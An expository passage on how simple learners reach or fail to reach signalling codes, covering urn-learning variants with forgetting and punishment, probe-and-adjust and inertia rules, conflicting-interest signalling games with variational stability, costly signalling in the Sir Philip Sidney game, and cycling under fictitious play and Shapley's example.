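One way to free a stuck pair is to disturb the players' memories. In Barrett's random-memory model, after every round each player multiplies every weight by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. An old habit can then shrink by chance until a new link can compete with it. In 100 runs of a million rounds each with three, four and eight states, all of his simulated pairs approached perfect success. With weaker noise, between 0.95 and 1.05, about 17% of four-state pairs were still failing after 300,000 rounds, but none of 100 were after ten million. These simulations, which are not backed by a proof, suggest that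 weak forgetting works but takes much longer.

Barrett and Zollman tested a more psychological rule, the adjustable reference point model, which Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Ido Erev developed to fit human behaviour. Weights decay by a fixed fraction each round, and players judge each payoff against a reference point that follows their recent payoffs. Barrett and Zollman compare this to a 1928 experiment in which monkeys used to banana rewards did worse at a task when they got lettuce instead.

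With the parameters Barrett and Zollman chose, the reference point of a pair stuck at a success rate of 2/3 settles near one half. A success then counts as +½ and a failure as −½. In the two states that share a signal, successes and failures roughly cancel out, so decay gradually erases the habit. With three equally likely states, only 3 pairs in 1,000 ended with a success rate below 80%.

At odds of 80:10:10, the speed of forgetting mattered more. When weights decayed by 0.1% per round, 36% of pairs ended with a success rate below 93%. At 1%, none did, and the average success rate was 98.6%. Faster forgetting lowered the average to 96.4% at 10% and 93.7% at 30%. This is because players forget part of their working code along with their mistakes.

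Barrett and Zollman's second model, smoothed reinforcement, avoids this loss. Whenever a player uses an option, the rule replaces the option's weight *q* with (1 − δ)*q* + δ × payoff. The player chooses options with probability proportional to e^(λ*q*). A large δ makes the player forget old payoffs quickly, and a large λ makes the player respond strongly to small differences in weight. In three-state games of 10,000 rounds, with λ = 10, the share of pairs that converged to an almost perfect code rose from 51% at δ = 0.001 to 99.9% at δ = 0.99. With λ = 5, no pair converged at any δ, because players kept choosing too randomly. The rule therefore works only if players strongly favour options that have paid off recently.

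### Punishing failures

Another change to the urn rule is to remove balls after a failure, always leaving at least one of each kind. Barrett ran 1,000 pairs for a million rounds with each of several combinations of reward and punishment:

| Balls added after success, removed after failure | Four states: pairs above 80% success | Eight states: pairs at 87.5% success or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
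| 3, 1 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 2, 1 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1, 1 | 99.2% | 18.5% |
| 1, 2 | 76.0% | not tested |

Most of this follows from how many balls a link gains per use. If a link succeeds with probability *r*, and players add *g* balls for a success and remove *l* for a failure, the average gain is *gr* − *l*(1 − *r*), which is positive only if *r* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). When two states share a signal equally, their links succeed half the time. Under the 1, 1 rule such links gain nothing on average, so the habit cannot build up. Under the 2, 1 rule a link only has to succeed more than a third of the time, so these links still gain balls and the trap remains, though it is weaker.

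Punishment also makes it harder for a pair to start coordinating. A pair with eight states starts out succeeding one time in eight, but under the 1, 1 rule a link must succeed more than half the time to grow. After a million rounds, about a fifth of these pairs were still succeeding less than half the time. They had probably not settled on any code, because each new link tended to disappear before the partner learned it. The best punishment therefore depends on the number of states, which the players may not know.

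### Probe and adjust

A player who probes and adjusts usually repeats its last choice for the same state or signal, but occasionally tries a random alternative. It keeps the alternative if the payoff is higher than last time, returns to the old choice if the payoff is lower, and tosses a coin if the two payoffs are equal. Skyrms (2014), in *Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error*, analyses a version in which only one player probes at a time.

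The coin toss lets the pair escape an imperfect code. Suppose the sender uses signal A for states 1 and 2 and signal B for state 3, and the receiver answers A with act 1 and both B and C with act 3. State 2 always fails. If the sender tries C in state 2, it fails again, but the payoff is no worse, so the coin toss may lead the sender to keep C. When state 2 next comes up, the receiver may try act 2 after C, succeed and keep it. Under the urn rule, both players would have to change in the same round, but here they can change separately.

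Skyrms shows that, when there are as many signals as states, perfect codes are the only arrangements that the players cannot leave. From any other arrangement, some sequence of probes leads to a perfect code. Let *k* be the length of the longest such sequence, and let *e* be the smallest probability of completing one. The probability of still not having a perfect code after *mk* probes is at most (1 − *e*)^*m*, which approaches zero as *m* grows. The argument holds however likely each state is, provided every state can occur.

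The rule has two drawbacks. Players never stop probing, so they keep making occasional mistakes, although Skyrms notes that they can avoid this by probing only after a failure. More seriously, they remember only the last payoff. If one slot machine pays out 90% of the time and another 50%, a player who probes and adjusts uses the better machine only 70% of the time, whereas a player following the urn rule eventually always uses it.

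The same weakness appears when there are too few signals. Suppose three states occur with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and there are two signals. The best pair gives state 3 its own signal and always answers the other signal with act 2, for a success rate of 80%. If the receiver tries act 1 when state 1 comes up, it succeeds, just as it last did with act 2. The coin toss may then lead it to switch to act 1, which lowers the success rate to 70%. Such a pair never settles and keeps moving between better and worse codes.

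### Win-stay, lose-randomise, and inertia

Under win-stay/lose-randomise, a player keeps a choice that has just worked, and after a failure picks at random for that state or signal. Barrett and Zollman prove that such pairs reach a perfect code with probability one if there are as many signals as states, however many states there are and however likely each one is. Whenever the sender uses one signal for two states, the pair must fail in at least one of them, and the sender may then pick an unused signal for that state. Once every state has its own signal, the receiver can correct its acts one failure at a time. As with probe and adjust, some lucky sequence of rounds always leads to a perfect code, and the pair cannot leave it.

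This rule is extremely sensitive to errors. If the receiver misreads a single signal, both players may change a correct choice, which causes more failures and more changes, and the code can break down.

*The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* adds inertia, the number of consecutive failures needed to make a player change a choice. The new choice must differ from the old one. The paper proves that pairs reach a perfect code with probability one, except in the two-state game when both players change after every failure. In that case each player's correction cancels the other's. If the sender switches from signal A to B in state 1, the receiver changes its response to A, which the sender no longer uses in that state. Of the 16 possible starting combinations, only the two that are already perfect codes succeed every time, and the other 14 lead to endless changes.

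Inertia of two or more fixes this and also protects the parts of a code that already work. Suppose states 1 and 2 share signal A, and state 1 succeeds. Each success in state 1 resets the receiver's count of failures for signal A, but not the sender's count for state 2. The sender therefore usually reaches its failure limit first and tries another signal for state 2, while the receiver keeps answering A with the act that is right for state 1.

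Too much inertia slows learning, and the best level rises with the size of the game. In the simulations it was about 3 for two states, 6 for five and 8 for ten. Pairs learned even faster when the receiver had more inertia than the sender. With five states, a sender with an inertia of 5 and a receiver with 7 did better than two players with 6. With ten states, even the best pairs needed almost 6,000 rounds to reach an average success rate of 90%.

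When there are fewer signals than states, every code fails in at least one state, so players who change their behaviour after a failure never settle. With three states and two signals, urn learners do better because they settle on a code that succeeds two-thirds of the time, the best possible rate.

### Letting one link exclude others

Changing only the starting weights can also help. Skyrms describes urn learners whose urns start almost empty, so the first success nearly fixes a choice. If signal A first succeeds in state 1, the sender will use A in state 1, and the receiver will answer A with act 1, almost every time. Signal A then fails in state 2, so only another signal can gain weight there. Simulated pairs with very small starting weights always learned to signal. The drawback is that these learners explore less, which matters when the first thing that works may not be the best. For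 instance, a player who starts with completely empty urns may commit to the worse of two slot machines.

Shearer builds this exclusion into how the players choose. The sender has one urn for each signal, containing balls that stand for states. If it sees state 2, for example, it draws a ball from the urn for signal A and sends A if the ball stands for state 2. Otherwise it moves on to the urn for B, and so on in a fixed order. If no ball matches, it sends nothing. The receiver has one urn for each act, containing balls that stand for signals, and goes through them in the same way. After a success, each player adds a ball to the urn that produced its choice.

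In the ordinary model, the sender's urn for state 2 contains no record of how often it has used signal A for state 1. In this model, each signal has its own urn, and balls for the two states compete in it. As the urn for A fills with balls for state 1, the sender becomes less likely to use A in state 2, so a bottleneck is hard to maintain. The sender also rarely moves on from A to another signal when it sees state 1, so state 1 rarely acquires a second signal.

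The proof in the paper's appendix does not fully support Shearer's claim that these players always reach an optimal code when there are as many signals as states. It assumes that learning converges, meaning that every proportion in every urn tends to 0 or 1, and shows that the limit must then be optimal. Even this is complete only for two states, where the proof must rule out a limit in which the urns for both signals fill with balls for state 1. This cannot happen because the sender would by then be using A almost every time in state 1, so the urn for B would gain too few balls for state 1 to crowd out those for state 2. Shearer says that the same proof works for larger games with many more terms, but does not give it.

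The proof lacks the step that the potential *H* supplies for ordinary urns. Without a Lyapunov function or some other argument, it doesn't rule out that the proportions settle between 0 and 1, or never settle. The simulations suggest that neither happens. In the reported five-state example, where the odds ranged from about 1% to 32%, 99.1% of 10,000 pairs had a chance of success above 99.9% after ten million rounds.

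The model also changes the game by letting players do nothing. The fixed order can make the pair succeed less often when there are few signals. With only one signal, the receiver always does the first act on its list, and the sender learns to use the signal only for the state that this act suits. If that state comes up 10% of the time, the pair succeeds at most 10% of the time, even if another state comes up in all the other rounds.

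## What happens when the sender's and receiver's payoffs differ?

When both players earn the same payoff, anything that helps one also helps the other. The proofs for urn learners depend on this, because the potential *H* measures both players' success. If the payoffs differ, a change that helps the sender may hurt the receiver, and there may be no single quantity that both of them increase. The conflict can be mild, as when the sender wants the receiver to choose the right act but finds some signals easier or more pleasant to send than others. It is more serious when the sender wants an act that the receiver would refuse if it knew the state, for example when a weak applicant wants a job meant for a strong one.

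Sahitaj and colleagues study which of these games simple learners can solve. Their learners use first-order methods, meaning that each player repeatedly shifts probability towards the options with the highest current payoffs.

### Beliefs that move with the sender

In an ordinary matrix game, the payoff of an option is a weighted average, with the partner's probabilities as the weights. In a signalling game, the receiver's best act depends on its belief about the state, which follows from the sender's behaviour by Bayes' rule. Suppose that two states are equally likely, and that the sender sends signal A with probability *x* in state 1 and *y* in state 2. After signal A, the receiver should believe that the state is 1 with probability

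*x* / (*x* + *y*).

Because this is a ratio, tiny changes in the sender's behaviour can have a large effect. If *x* is 0.01 and *y* is zero, signal A proves that the state is 1. If *y* rises to 0.01, the signal carries no information, and if it rises to 0.03, state 2 becomes three times as likely as state 1. If the sender never uses signal A, the ratio is 0/0 and Bayes' rule gives no belief. Sahitaj and colleagues therefore define their payoff comparisons only where every signal has a positive probability.

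The ratio matters because the receiver adjusts its response to a rare signal as fast as its response to a common one. If the receiver scaled each adjustment by how often the signal occurs, the denominator would cancel and the payoffs would be weighted averages again.

### Two conditions for convergence from any start

Let *q* be the list of the sender's probabilities for each signal in each state and the receiver's probabilities for each act after each signal. Let *g*(*q*) be a list of the same length giving how much more or less each option would earn than a fixed reference option. In the formulas below, a dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

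The first condition is monotonicity. Roughly, options must become less rewarding, compared with the alternatives, as players choose them more often, in the way that a road gets slower as more drivers take it. In symbols,

(*g*(*q*) − *g*(*q*′)) · (*q* − *q*′) ≤ 0 for every *q* and *q*′.

The Minty condition is weaker and concerns one particular equilibrium *q*\*. Wherever the players are, their payoffs must not, on balance, push them away from it:

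*g*(*q*) · (*q* − *q*\*) ≤ 0 for every *q*.

If a game is monotone, all its equilibria satisfy the Minty condition. In matrix games, a strong form of monotonicity makes simple first-order methods converge from any start, but the Minty condition alone doesn't. In matching pennies, the sum in the Minty condition is always zero, so the payoffs push the players neither towards the equilibrium nor away from it, and simple methods can circle forever. Convergence then requires extragradient or optimistic methods, which look a step ahead.

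A game with two strict equilibria cannot satisfy the Minty condition, because at either one players lower their payoffs by moving toward the other. This rules out Lewis's game, whose two shared codes are both strict equilibria. The condition can also fail in a game with only one equilibrium, as an example from Sahitaj and colleagues shows.

### A game in which both conditions fail

There are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The receiver earns 1 if its act matches the state and nothing otherwise. The sender also earns 1 if the act matches the state, and a further 3/2 if its signal matches the state. The sender therefore earns at least 3/2 by being honest and at most 1 by lying. In the only equilibrium, the sender is honest and the receiver believes it.

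If the players instead use the opposite code, the sender sends signal 2 in state 1 and signal 1 in state 2, and the receiver answers signal 1 with act 2 and signal 2 with act 1. The act is always right, so each player earns 1. The table compares each current choice with the honest one, holding the partner's behaviour fixed.

| Current choice | Payoff | Payoff of the honest choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
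| Sender: signal 2 in state 1 | 1 | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| Sender: signal 1 in state 2 | 1 | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| Receiver: act 2 after signal 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Receiver: act 1 after signal 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

All four choices have probability 1 now and probability 0 in the honest equilibrium, so the Minty sum is −1/2 − 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 1. The Minty condition requires a sum of zero or less, so it fails, and so does monotonicity.

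Learners would still leave the opposite code. The sender gains by becoming honest whatever the receiver does, and once the sender has changed, the receiver gains by following. The Minty condition adds up both players' incentives at a single moment, so it does not account for the receiver's incentive reversing later.

Weighting each row by how often its state or signal occurs removes the ratio and halves every difference. The sum is still positive, at 1/2, so the example doesn't show that Bayes' rule is the cause. Global conditions of this kind are hard to satisfy even when beliefs don't change.

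### Strict equilibria are stable nearby

Sahitaj and colleagues therefore use a local condition, variational stability, which Panayotis Mertikopoulos and Zhengyuan Zhou introduced for other games. An equilibrium *q*\* is variationally stable if *g*(*q*) · (*q* − *q*\*) is negative at every other point *q* in some neighbourhood of *q*\*, so near *q*\* the payoffs always push the players, on balance, back towards it.

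Their main theorem is that an equilibrium that uses every signal is variationally stable exactly when it is strict. They assume equal numbers of states, signals and acts, so a strict equilibrium that uses every signal must give each state its own signal.

An equilibrium in which a player splits its choices between two options with equal payoffs can't be variationally stable. Moving a little probability from one option to the other leaves the sum at zero, but variational stability requires it to be negative.

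For the other direction, let *d* be the sum of the absolute differences between *q* and *q*\*. Every error counts twice in *d*, because the wrong option gains the probability that the right one loses, so the players' error probabilities add up to *d*/2. Let δ be the smallest loss from any single wrong choice at the equilibrium. If the payoffs stayed as they are there, the sum would be at most −δ*d*/2. The payoffs do change as the players move away, but each by at most *L* × *d*, for a constant *L*, which adds at most *Ld*² to the sum. Therefore

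*g*(*q*) · (*q* − *q*\*) ≤ −δ*d*/2 + *Ld*²,

which is negative whenever *d* is positive and less than δ/(2*L*).

In the worked game, a lying sender loses 5/2 at the equilibrium by giving up both the reward for honesty and the right act. A receiver who chooses the wrong act loses 1, so δ = 1. The constant *L* is the larger of 1, which is the most that a change of act can alter the sender's payoff, and 4, which is twice the most that it can alter the receiver's payoff, divided by the probability of the rarest state (2 × 1 ÷ 1/2). So *L* = 4, and the guaranteed radius is 1/8.

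The sender can send the wrong signal in either state, and the receiver can choose the wrong act after either signal, so four errors are possible in this game. The radius of 1/8 means that the four error probabilities must add up to less than 1/16. If they are equal, each must be below 1/64, or about 1.6%.

This guarantee is very cautious. The sender's part of the sum is never positive, because honesty always benefits the sender. The receiver's part can be positive only if each signal comes more often from the wrong state than from the right one, which requires the sender's two error probabilities to add up to more than 1. So whenever they add up to 1 or less, the payoffs push the pair towards the honest equilibrium, however the receiver behaves.

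The radius shrinks when one state is rare. If the rarer state had a probability of 1/10, *L* would be 20, and the errors would have to add up to less than 1/80. Suppose the sender lies one time in ten in the common state and never in the rare one. The signal for the rare state then comes from the common state almost half the time, so a small error in the common state makes the rare state's signal nearly uninformative.

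Two families of learning rules, online mirror ascent and regularised dual averaging, converge to a variationally stable equilibrium in the last-iterate sense if they start close enough to it. Online mirror ascent, in its usual form, multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that grows with that option's payoff. Regularised dual averaging adds up past payoffs and favours the options with the highest totals. The theorem does not guarantee convergence from every point within the radius.

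Learners can get stuck at an equilibrium that is not variationally stable. For example, partial pooling in the three-state Lewis game uses every signal and is not strict, so it is not variationally stable, but urn learners converge to it with positive probability.

### Honest-signalling games

For one class of games, Sahitaj and colleagues also prove convergence from any start, though only of average play. They call them honest-signalling games and make two assumptions:

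- If the receiver is certain of the state after an honest signal, one act is strictly best.
- In every state, the worst payoff the sender can get by being honest is higher than the best payoff it can get by lying.

The worked game qualifies because 3/2 is greater than 1. The result applies to learners with vanishing regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have gained by always using some fixed alternative. Under suitable learning rules, the average regret per round tends to zero, and the long-run record of play approaches a set of patterns called coarse correlated equilibria. This set is usually large and can include patterns in which the players' choices depend on each other in ways that no ordinary equilibrium allows.

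In an honest-signalling game, the set contains only the honest equilibrium. Any lie would earn less than honesty in the same state, so a sender who kept lying in a fixed share of rounds would regret it. Once lies have disappeared from the long-run record, each signal identifies its state, so a receiver who kept choosing the wrong act would also regret it.

Average convergence is a stronger result here than in matching pennies because the average settles on a single choice in each situation, so the share of rounds with any other choice must tend to zero. The players may never stop making mistakes, but their mistakes become increasingly rare.

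The second assumption is strong, because it makes the sender honest no matter how the receiver responds. Lewis's game doesn't meet it, and neither does a typical version of Michael Spence's job-market game, in which workers pay for education to show their ability. If employers ignored education, an able worker would do better without it.

### What simulated learners do

Sahitaj and colleagues also simulated seven kinds of game with two states, two signals and two acts. They ran each of four methods on each game 50 times from starting points near an equilibrium and 50 times from random ones. Projected gradient ascent, mirror ascent and optimistic mirror ascent used exact expected payoffs and ran for 2,000 rounds. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, learned from sampled plays and ran for 240 rounds of 512 plays each. A run counted as converged if it ended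 within 0.01 of a target equilibrium.

| Game | What they proved | What happened in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One separating equilibrium, strict | Mirror ascent and dual averaging converge from nearby; average play converges from any start if the game is an honest-signalling game | Every run converged |
| Several strict equilibria, at least one of them separating | The same local result near each separating equilibrium | Every run converged, and the starting point decided where |
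| One pooling equilibrium, strict | Nothing, because one signal is unused | Every run converged except one PPO run |
| Several pooling equilibria | Nothing | 48% to 56% of runs converged from nearby and 82% to 84% from random starts; for PPO, 88% and 98% |
| One equilibrium, in which players randomise | It is not variationally stable | No run converged, except with the optimistic method, where all did |

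The local theorem doesn't cover projected gradient ascent or PPO, so even their successes with a separating equilibrium are only observations. The simulations used the step sizes that had given the best convergence in earlier tests, so the successes are a best case and the failures are less likely to have come from poor tuning.

When the game had several pooling equilibria, starting near one surprisingly made convergence less likely. Sahitaj and colleagues suggest that some runs became trapped near the boundary, and the payoffs could explain how. The sender in this game cares only whether the receiver chooses one particular act. If the receiver chooses it after both signals, the sender earns the same from either and has no reason to stop using the second one, so learning halts a little short of pure pooling. In the local runs of the three gradient methods, the average final distance from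 a target was only about 0.02, so many of these "failures" were probably pairs that had settled on an uninformative pattern just outside the tolerance.

In the game with one mixed equilibrium, by contrast, most learners kept changing their strategies. The game is based on a model of reputation by David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A firm is sane with probability 0.6 and otherwise crazy. A sane firm can accommodate a rival or attack it, while a crazy firm always attacks. The rival then stays or leaves. Staying earns the rival 1 against a sane firm and −1 against a crazy one, while leaving earns nothing. The sane firm earns 2 by accommodating, 1 by attacking a rival who stays, and 4 by attacking one who leaves.

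If the sane firm never attacked, an attack would prove that the firm was crazy, the rival would leave, and the sane firm would do better by attacking. If the sane firm always attacked, the rival would stay, and the sane firm would do better by not attacking. In equilibrium, the sane firm attacks two-thirds of the time. Half of all attacks then come from a sane firm, so the rival is indifferent between staying and leaving, and can stay two-thirds of the time. This makes the sane firm indifferent too, since its expected payoff from attacking is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, the same as its payoff from not attacking.

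Neither player has a reason to keep to exactly these probabilities, and each one's adjustments change what is best for the other. The optimistic method uses the latest payoffs twice, once to update and once as a forecast of the next round. The forecast damps the players' reactions to each other, and the pair reached the equilibrium after a median of about 40 rounds from nearby starts and 70 from random ones. Sahitaj and colleagues observed this convergence but leave open when and why it happens.

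With four states instead of two, the pattern was the same, but the optimistic method became far slower. From starts near the mixed equilibrium, no run had converged after 2,000 rounds, but all had after 12,000. From random starts, 82% converged, and the other 18% stayed far from the equilibrium.

### Costly and partly honest signals

Biologists and economists have found similar mixed equilibria in games where signalling lowers the sender's payoff. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a child is either needy or healthy and may signal to a parent, who then decides whether to give the child some food. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, set out the payoffs. Without the food, a needy child loses *a* and a healthy child loses a smaller amount, *b*. The parent loses *d* by giving the food away, and the child loses *c* by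 signalling. Because they are related, each also counts a fraction *k* of the other's payoff as its own.

If *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5, *d* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, the parent gains from feeding a needy child (0.5 × 0.8 > 0.3) but not a healthy one (0.5 × 0.5 < 0.3). A healthy child still wants the food, because being fed is worth 0.35 to it after subtracting *kd* = 0.15 for the parent's loss. The same calculation gives 0.65 for a needy child. If signalling costs between 0.35 and 0.65, only needy children gain from it, and fully honest signalling is an equilibrium.

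Suppose that signalling lowers a child's payoff by only 0.14 and that one child in five is needy. Full honesty would break down, because healthy children would signal too. But there is a hybrid equilibrium in which all needy children and half of the healthy ones signal, and the parent gives in response to a signal 40% of the time. A signal is then only partly reliable. It raises the probability that the child is needy from 1/5 to 1/3, where the parent is indifferent between giving and keeping. A healthy child is also indifferent, since a 40% chance of gaining 0.35 exactly offsets the 0.14 lost by signalling.

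Huttegger and colleagues study these equilibria under the replicator dynamics, with one population of senders and another of receivers. In their version of Spence's game, pooling is always stable, and the separating equilibrium is stable if signals are costly enough for it to exist. The hybrid equilibrium is a "spiralling centre". Populations that contain only its four strategies circle around it forever. Populations that start nearby but also contain other strategies spiral towards it as those strategies die out. With a small amount of mutation, populations instead settle at a point close to the hybrid equilibrium.

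Kane and Zollman simulated 1,000 randomly chosen Sidney games in which fully honest signalling was an equilibrium, each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the games, the honest equilibrium had an extremely small basin of attraction. In a second sample, signal costs were too low to sustain full honesty, and populations reached the hybrid equilibrium, in which signalling is partly honest, significantly more often than those in the first sample reached the fully honest one. The hybrid equilibrium was most likely when signal costs were low but not close to zero. Kane and Zollman also gave senders a choice between a high-cost and a low-cost signal, and concluded that partly honest signalling should evolve far more often than either fully honest signalling or no signalling.

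These results count against the handicap principle, Amotz Zahavi's idea that signals must be costly to be honest. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) argues against it more generally. Honest signals can have any cost at equilibrium and can even benefit the sender, as they do in the worked game above. Honesty depends instead on the trade-offs a sender faces when it considers a dishonest signal.

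Evolving populations may not behave like two individual learners, and in 2014 Huttegger and colleagues knew of no results on reinforcement learning with conflicting interests or costly signals. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had two reinforcement learners play the Sidney game for 500 rounds, choosing at random in the first 50, and repeated this 1,000 times for each set of payoffs. The sender's most common strategy was never to signal. The receiver learned always to keep the resource in 97% of runs with one set of payoffs, and always to give it in 95% of runs with another.

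Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's result is weak evidence that learners won't develop honest signals. They kept the sender either needy or not needy for a whole run, so the receiver had nothing to learn from a signal. They also argue that signalling is never worthwhile, but they hold the receiver's act fixed, which leaves out receivers who give only when they see a signal.

### Communication outside equilibrium

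Players communicate in some signalling games that have no informative equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues discuss a game with free signals in which the sender always wants the receiver to choose the act "high", and the receiver wants to match the state, which is high 40% of the time. In every equilibrium, the signals are uninformative and the receiver always chooses "low". The sender then earns 0.48 on average, compared with 0.88 under honest signalling and 1 if it could lie to a trusting receiver.

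In a simulated small population, where individuals copy successful strategies and occasionally try a random one, players spent 57% of the time signalling perfectly and 19% in equilibrium. The sender gains 0.40 by moving from pooling to honesty but only 0.12 by moving from honesty to lying, so chance copying is more likely to move the population into honesty than out of it. The effect fades as the population grows.

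Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, found something similar when only the sender learns. The state is one of a set of evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its act to equal the state, while the sender wants the act to be higher than the state by a fixed amount, its bias. The sender uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the payoff of each message in each state and mostly sends the message with the highest estimate. The receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and plays the best response to it.

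Without bias, every simulated sender settled on a code. With 21 states, these codes gave the players at least 98% of the value of full information, even when the sender's messages were meaningless at the start, but none was perfect. The sender occasionally sends random messages, so the receiver chooses acts closer to the middle of the range than it otherwise would. The sender learns to exaggerate to make up for this, and neighbouring states near the ends of the range come to share messages.

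Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender never settles when its bias is larger than half the distance between neighbouring states. They show that learning can converge only to a point near an equilibrium, and that the probability of this happening is zero. The theorem of Sahitaj and colleagues suggests the same conclusion, although their game has a finite set of acts. There are as many messages as states, so a strict equilibrium that used every message would have to reveal every state, but with such a bias the sender would always prefer to exaggerate.

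In the simulations, the sender used the same message for the highest states, while in lower states it kept switching to the messages used for slightly higher ones. Once the receiver adjusted to a message's new meaning, exaggerating no longer benefited the sender, and it switched again. The message previously used for the lowest state was then sent almost only by accident, so the receiver treated it as uninformative and responded with an act near the middle. The sender then began using that message for states near the middle, and the rotation continued.

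This sender and receiver never stop changing, but both earn more on average than in the game's best equilibrium. The result may depend on how fast the receiver learns. Calvano and colleagues show that their results also hold when the receiver learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information, and that communication might even collapse.

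## Why can learning go round for ever?

The biased sender in the previous section never settled because every code it adopted lost its advantage once the receiver adjusted. The simplest such case is a sender who wants the receiver to guess wrong.

### A sender who gains from mistakes

Take two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The receiver earns 1 if its act matches the state, and the sender earns 1 if it doesn't. With probability *p* the sender uses the code "A for state 1, B for state 2", and otherwise it uses the opposite code. With probability *q* the receiver reads the signals by the first code, and otherwise by the opposite one. The receiver is right whenever both use the same code, which has probability

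*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose both probabilities start at 0.8 and the players adjust one after the other:

| *p* | *q* | Receiver is right | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 68% | Sender, by lowering *p* |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 32% | Receiver, by lowering *q* |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 68% | Sender, by raising *p* |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 32% | Receiver, by raising *q* |

The fourth change brings the pair back to the first row. The only point at which neither agent can gain by changing is *p* = *q* = 1/2, where the signals carry no information.

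Adjusting in small steps at the same time doesn't help the agents settle. Let *u* = *p* − 1/2 and *v* = *q* − 1/2. The receiver is right with probability 1/2 + 2*uv*, so a step of size η changes *u* by −2η*v* and *v* by 2η*u*. This multiplies *u*² + *v*² by 1 + 4η². With η = 0.1, the pair moves about 2% farther from the equilibrium every round, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. It would stay on the same circle only if the steps were infinitely small.

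### Chaos, with some information getting through

When each agent has two plans, a point in a square describes the pair's position. Paths in a plane cannot cross, so they must approach a point, end up cycling, or do some combination of the two, as *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) explains. With more plans, the paths can be chaotic, meaning that two paths that start almost together drift apart until the position of one gives no clue to that of the other.

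Elliott Wagner found such chaos in 2012 in a signalling game with free signals and exactly opposed interests. The payoffs resemble those of rock-paper-scissors, and large populations of senders and receivers follow the replicator dynamics. The signals are meaningless in every equilibrium, but the populations never reach one. At most moments the senders use some signal more often in one state than in another, so that signal carries information about the state.

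Huttegger and colleagues measure this information by how far a signal shifts the probabilities of the states. In the loop above, signal A shifts the probability of state 1 from 50% to either 80% or 20%, which is about 0.28 bits in every row of the table. The receiver gains nothing from this information in the long run, because half the time it reads the signals by the wrong code. It also gains nothing in the long run under the replicator dynamics when interests are exactly opposed and no plan dies out. A plan that earned more than the average in the long run would take over, so every plan must earn what it would at equilibrium.

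Huttegger and colleagues describe the chaos Wagner found as a strange attractor, meaning a tangled set that draws in nearby paths, but Wagner found no attractor. Wagner's result fits a general property of the replicator dynamics in games with opposed interests. If such a game has an equilibrium that uses every plan, the sum of the logarithms of the plans' current shares, each weighted by the plan's share at that equilibrium, never changes. A population that starts away from the equilibrium therefore cannot approach it.

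### Switching in step

Players who want the same thing can also go round for ever. For example, two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each steps to the north side or the south side. They earn 1 each if they choose different sides and pass, and nothing if they choose the same side and collide.

Both use fictitious play, so each makes the best reply to the other's past frequencies. In the version that Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) study in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, players begin with a weight for each of the partner's options, as if they had already seen it that many times, and add 1 whenever they see it again. Suppose both people start with a weight of 1 for north and 1.5 for south:

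| Round | Weight for north | Weight for south | Both choose | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | North | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | South | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | North | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 | South | 0 |

The two players switch sides in step and collide in every round, a pattern called in-phase cycling. Yet each chooses north half the time, and their average frequencies settle on the equilibrium in which both toss a coin. Players who really tossed coins would get past each other in half the rounds. In the two-state Lewis game, pairs who both change their choice after every failure get stuck in much the same way.

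The cycle would end if the two agents reached a strict equilibrium once, since Fudenberg and Kreps show that fictitious play never leaves one. But these agents have the same starting weights and experience, so they always make the same choice and never reach one.

Even players who start differently may never happen to play an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps give a game with two rows and three columns in which one pair of choices is a strict equilibrium worth 8 to the first player and 4.7 to the second. The players reach it in round 8 and stay there. If the 4.7 is lowered to 4, the pair is still a strict equilibrium, but from the same starting weights the second player never tries the column it requires. The players cycle among the other choices instead, and at the average frequencies of those choices the first player can expect 3.2 and the second 2.33.

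Fudenberg and Kreps conclude that the right test is whether the behaviour players intend in each round converges, not whether their averages settle. This is hard to achieve at an equilibrium where players randomise, because a player who exactly maximises its payoff almost always has one best choice. They therefore give each player small random changes in payoff that the partner cannot see, so that the player always has a definite preference but its choices look random from outside. They prove that behaviour then converges with probability one in games where each player has two options and the only equilibrium is randomised. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, pursue a similar goal by modifying the learning rule so that the strategies in each round, as well as the averages, approach the set of equilibria.

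### Shapley's cycle

By the early 1960s, mathematicians had proved that the averages of fictitious play reach equilibrium when interests are exactly opposed, and also when each player has only two options. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Shapley showed that this can fail as soon as each player has three. In his numerical example, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

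| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player, who wants to be one step away. If both start with option 1, the column player eventually moves to 3 and the row player follows. The column player then moves to 2, and the row player follows again. When the column player moves back to 1 and the row player follows, the cycle starts over.

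The runs get longer, as they do in matching pennies, but there each run is a shrinking share of all the rounds so far, so the averages settle. Here each run is about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so each full cycle is almost ten times as long as the previous one. The latest run always makes up nearly a third of all the rounds so far, so the averages cycle for ever.

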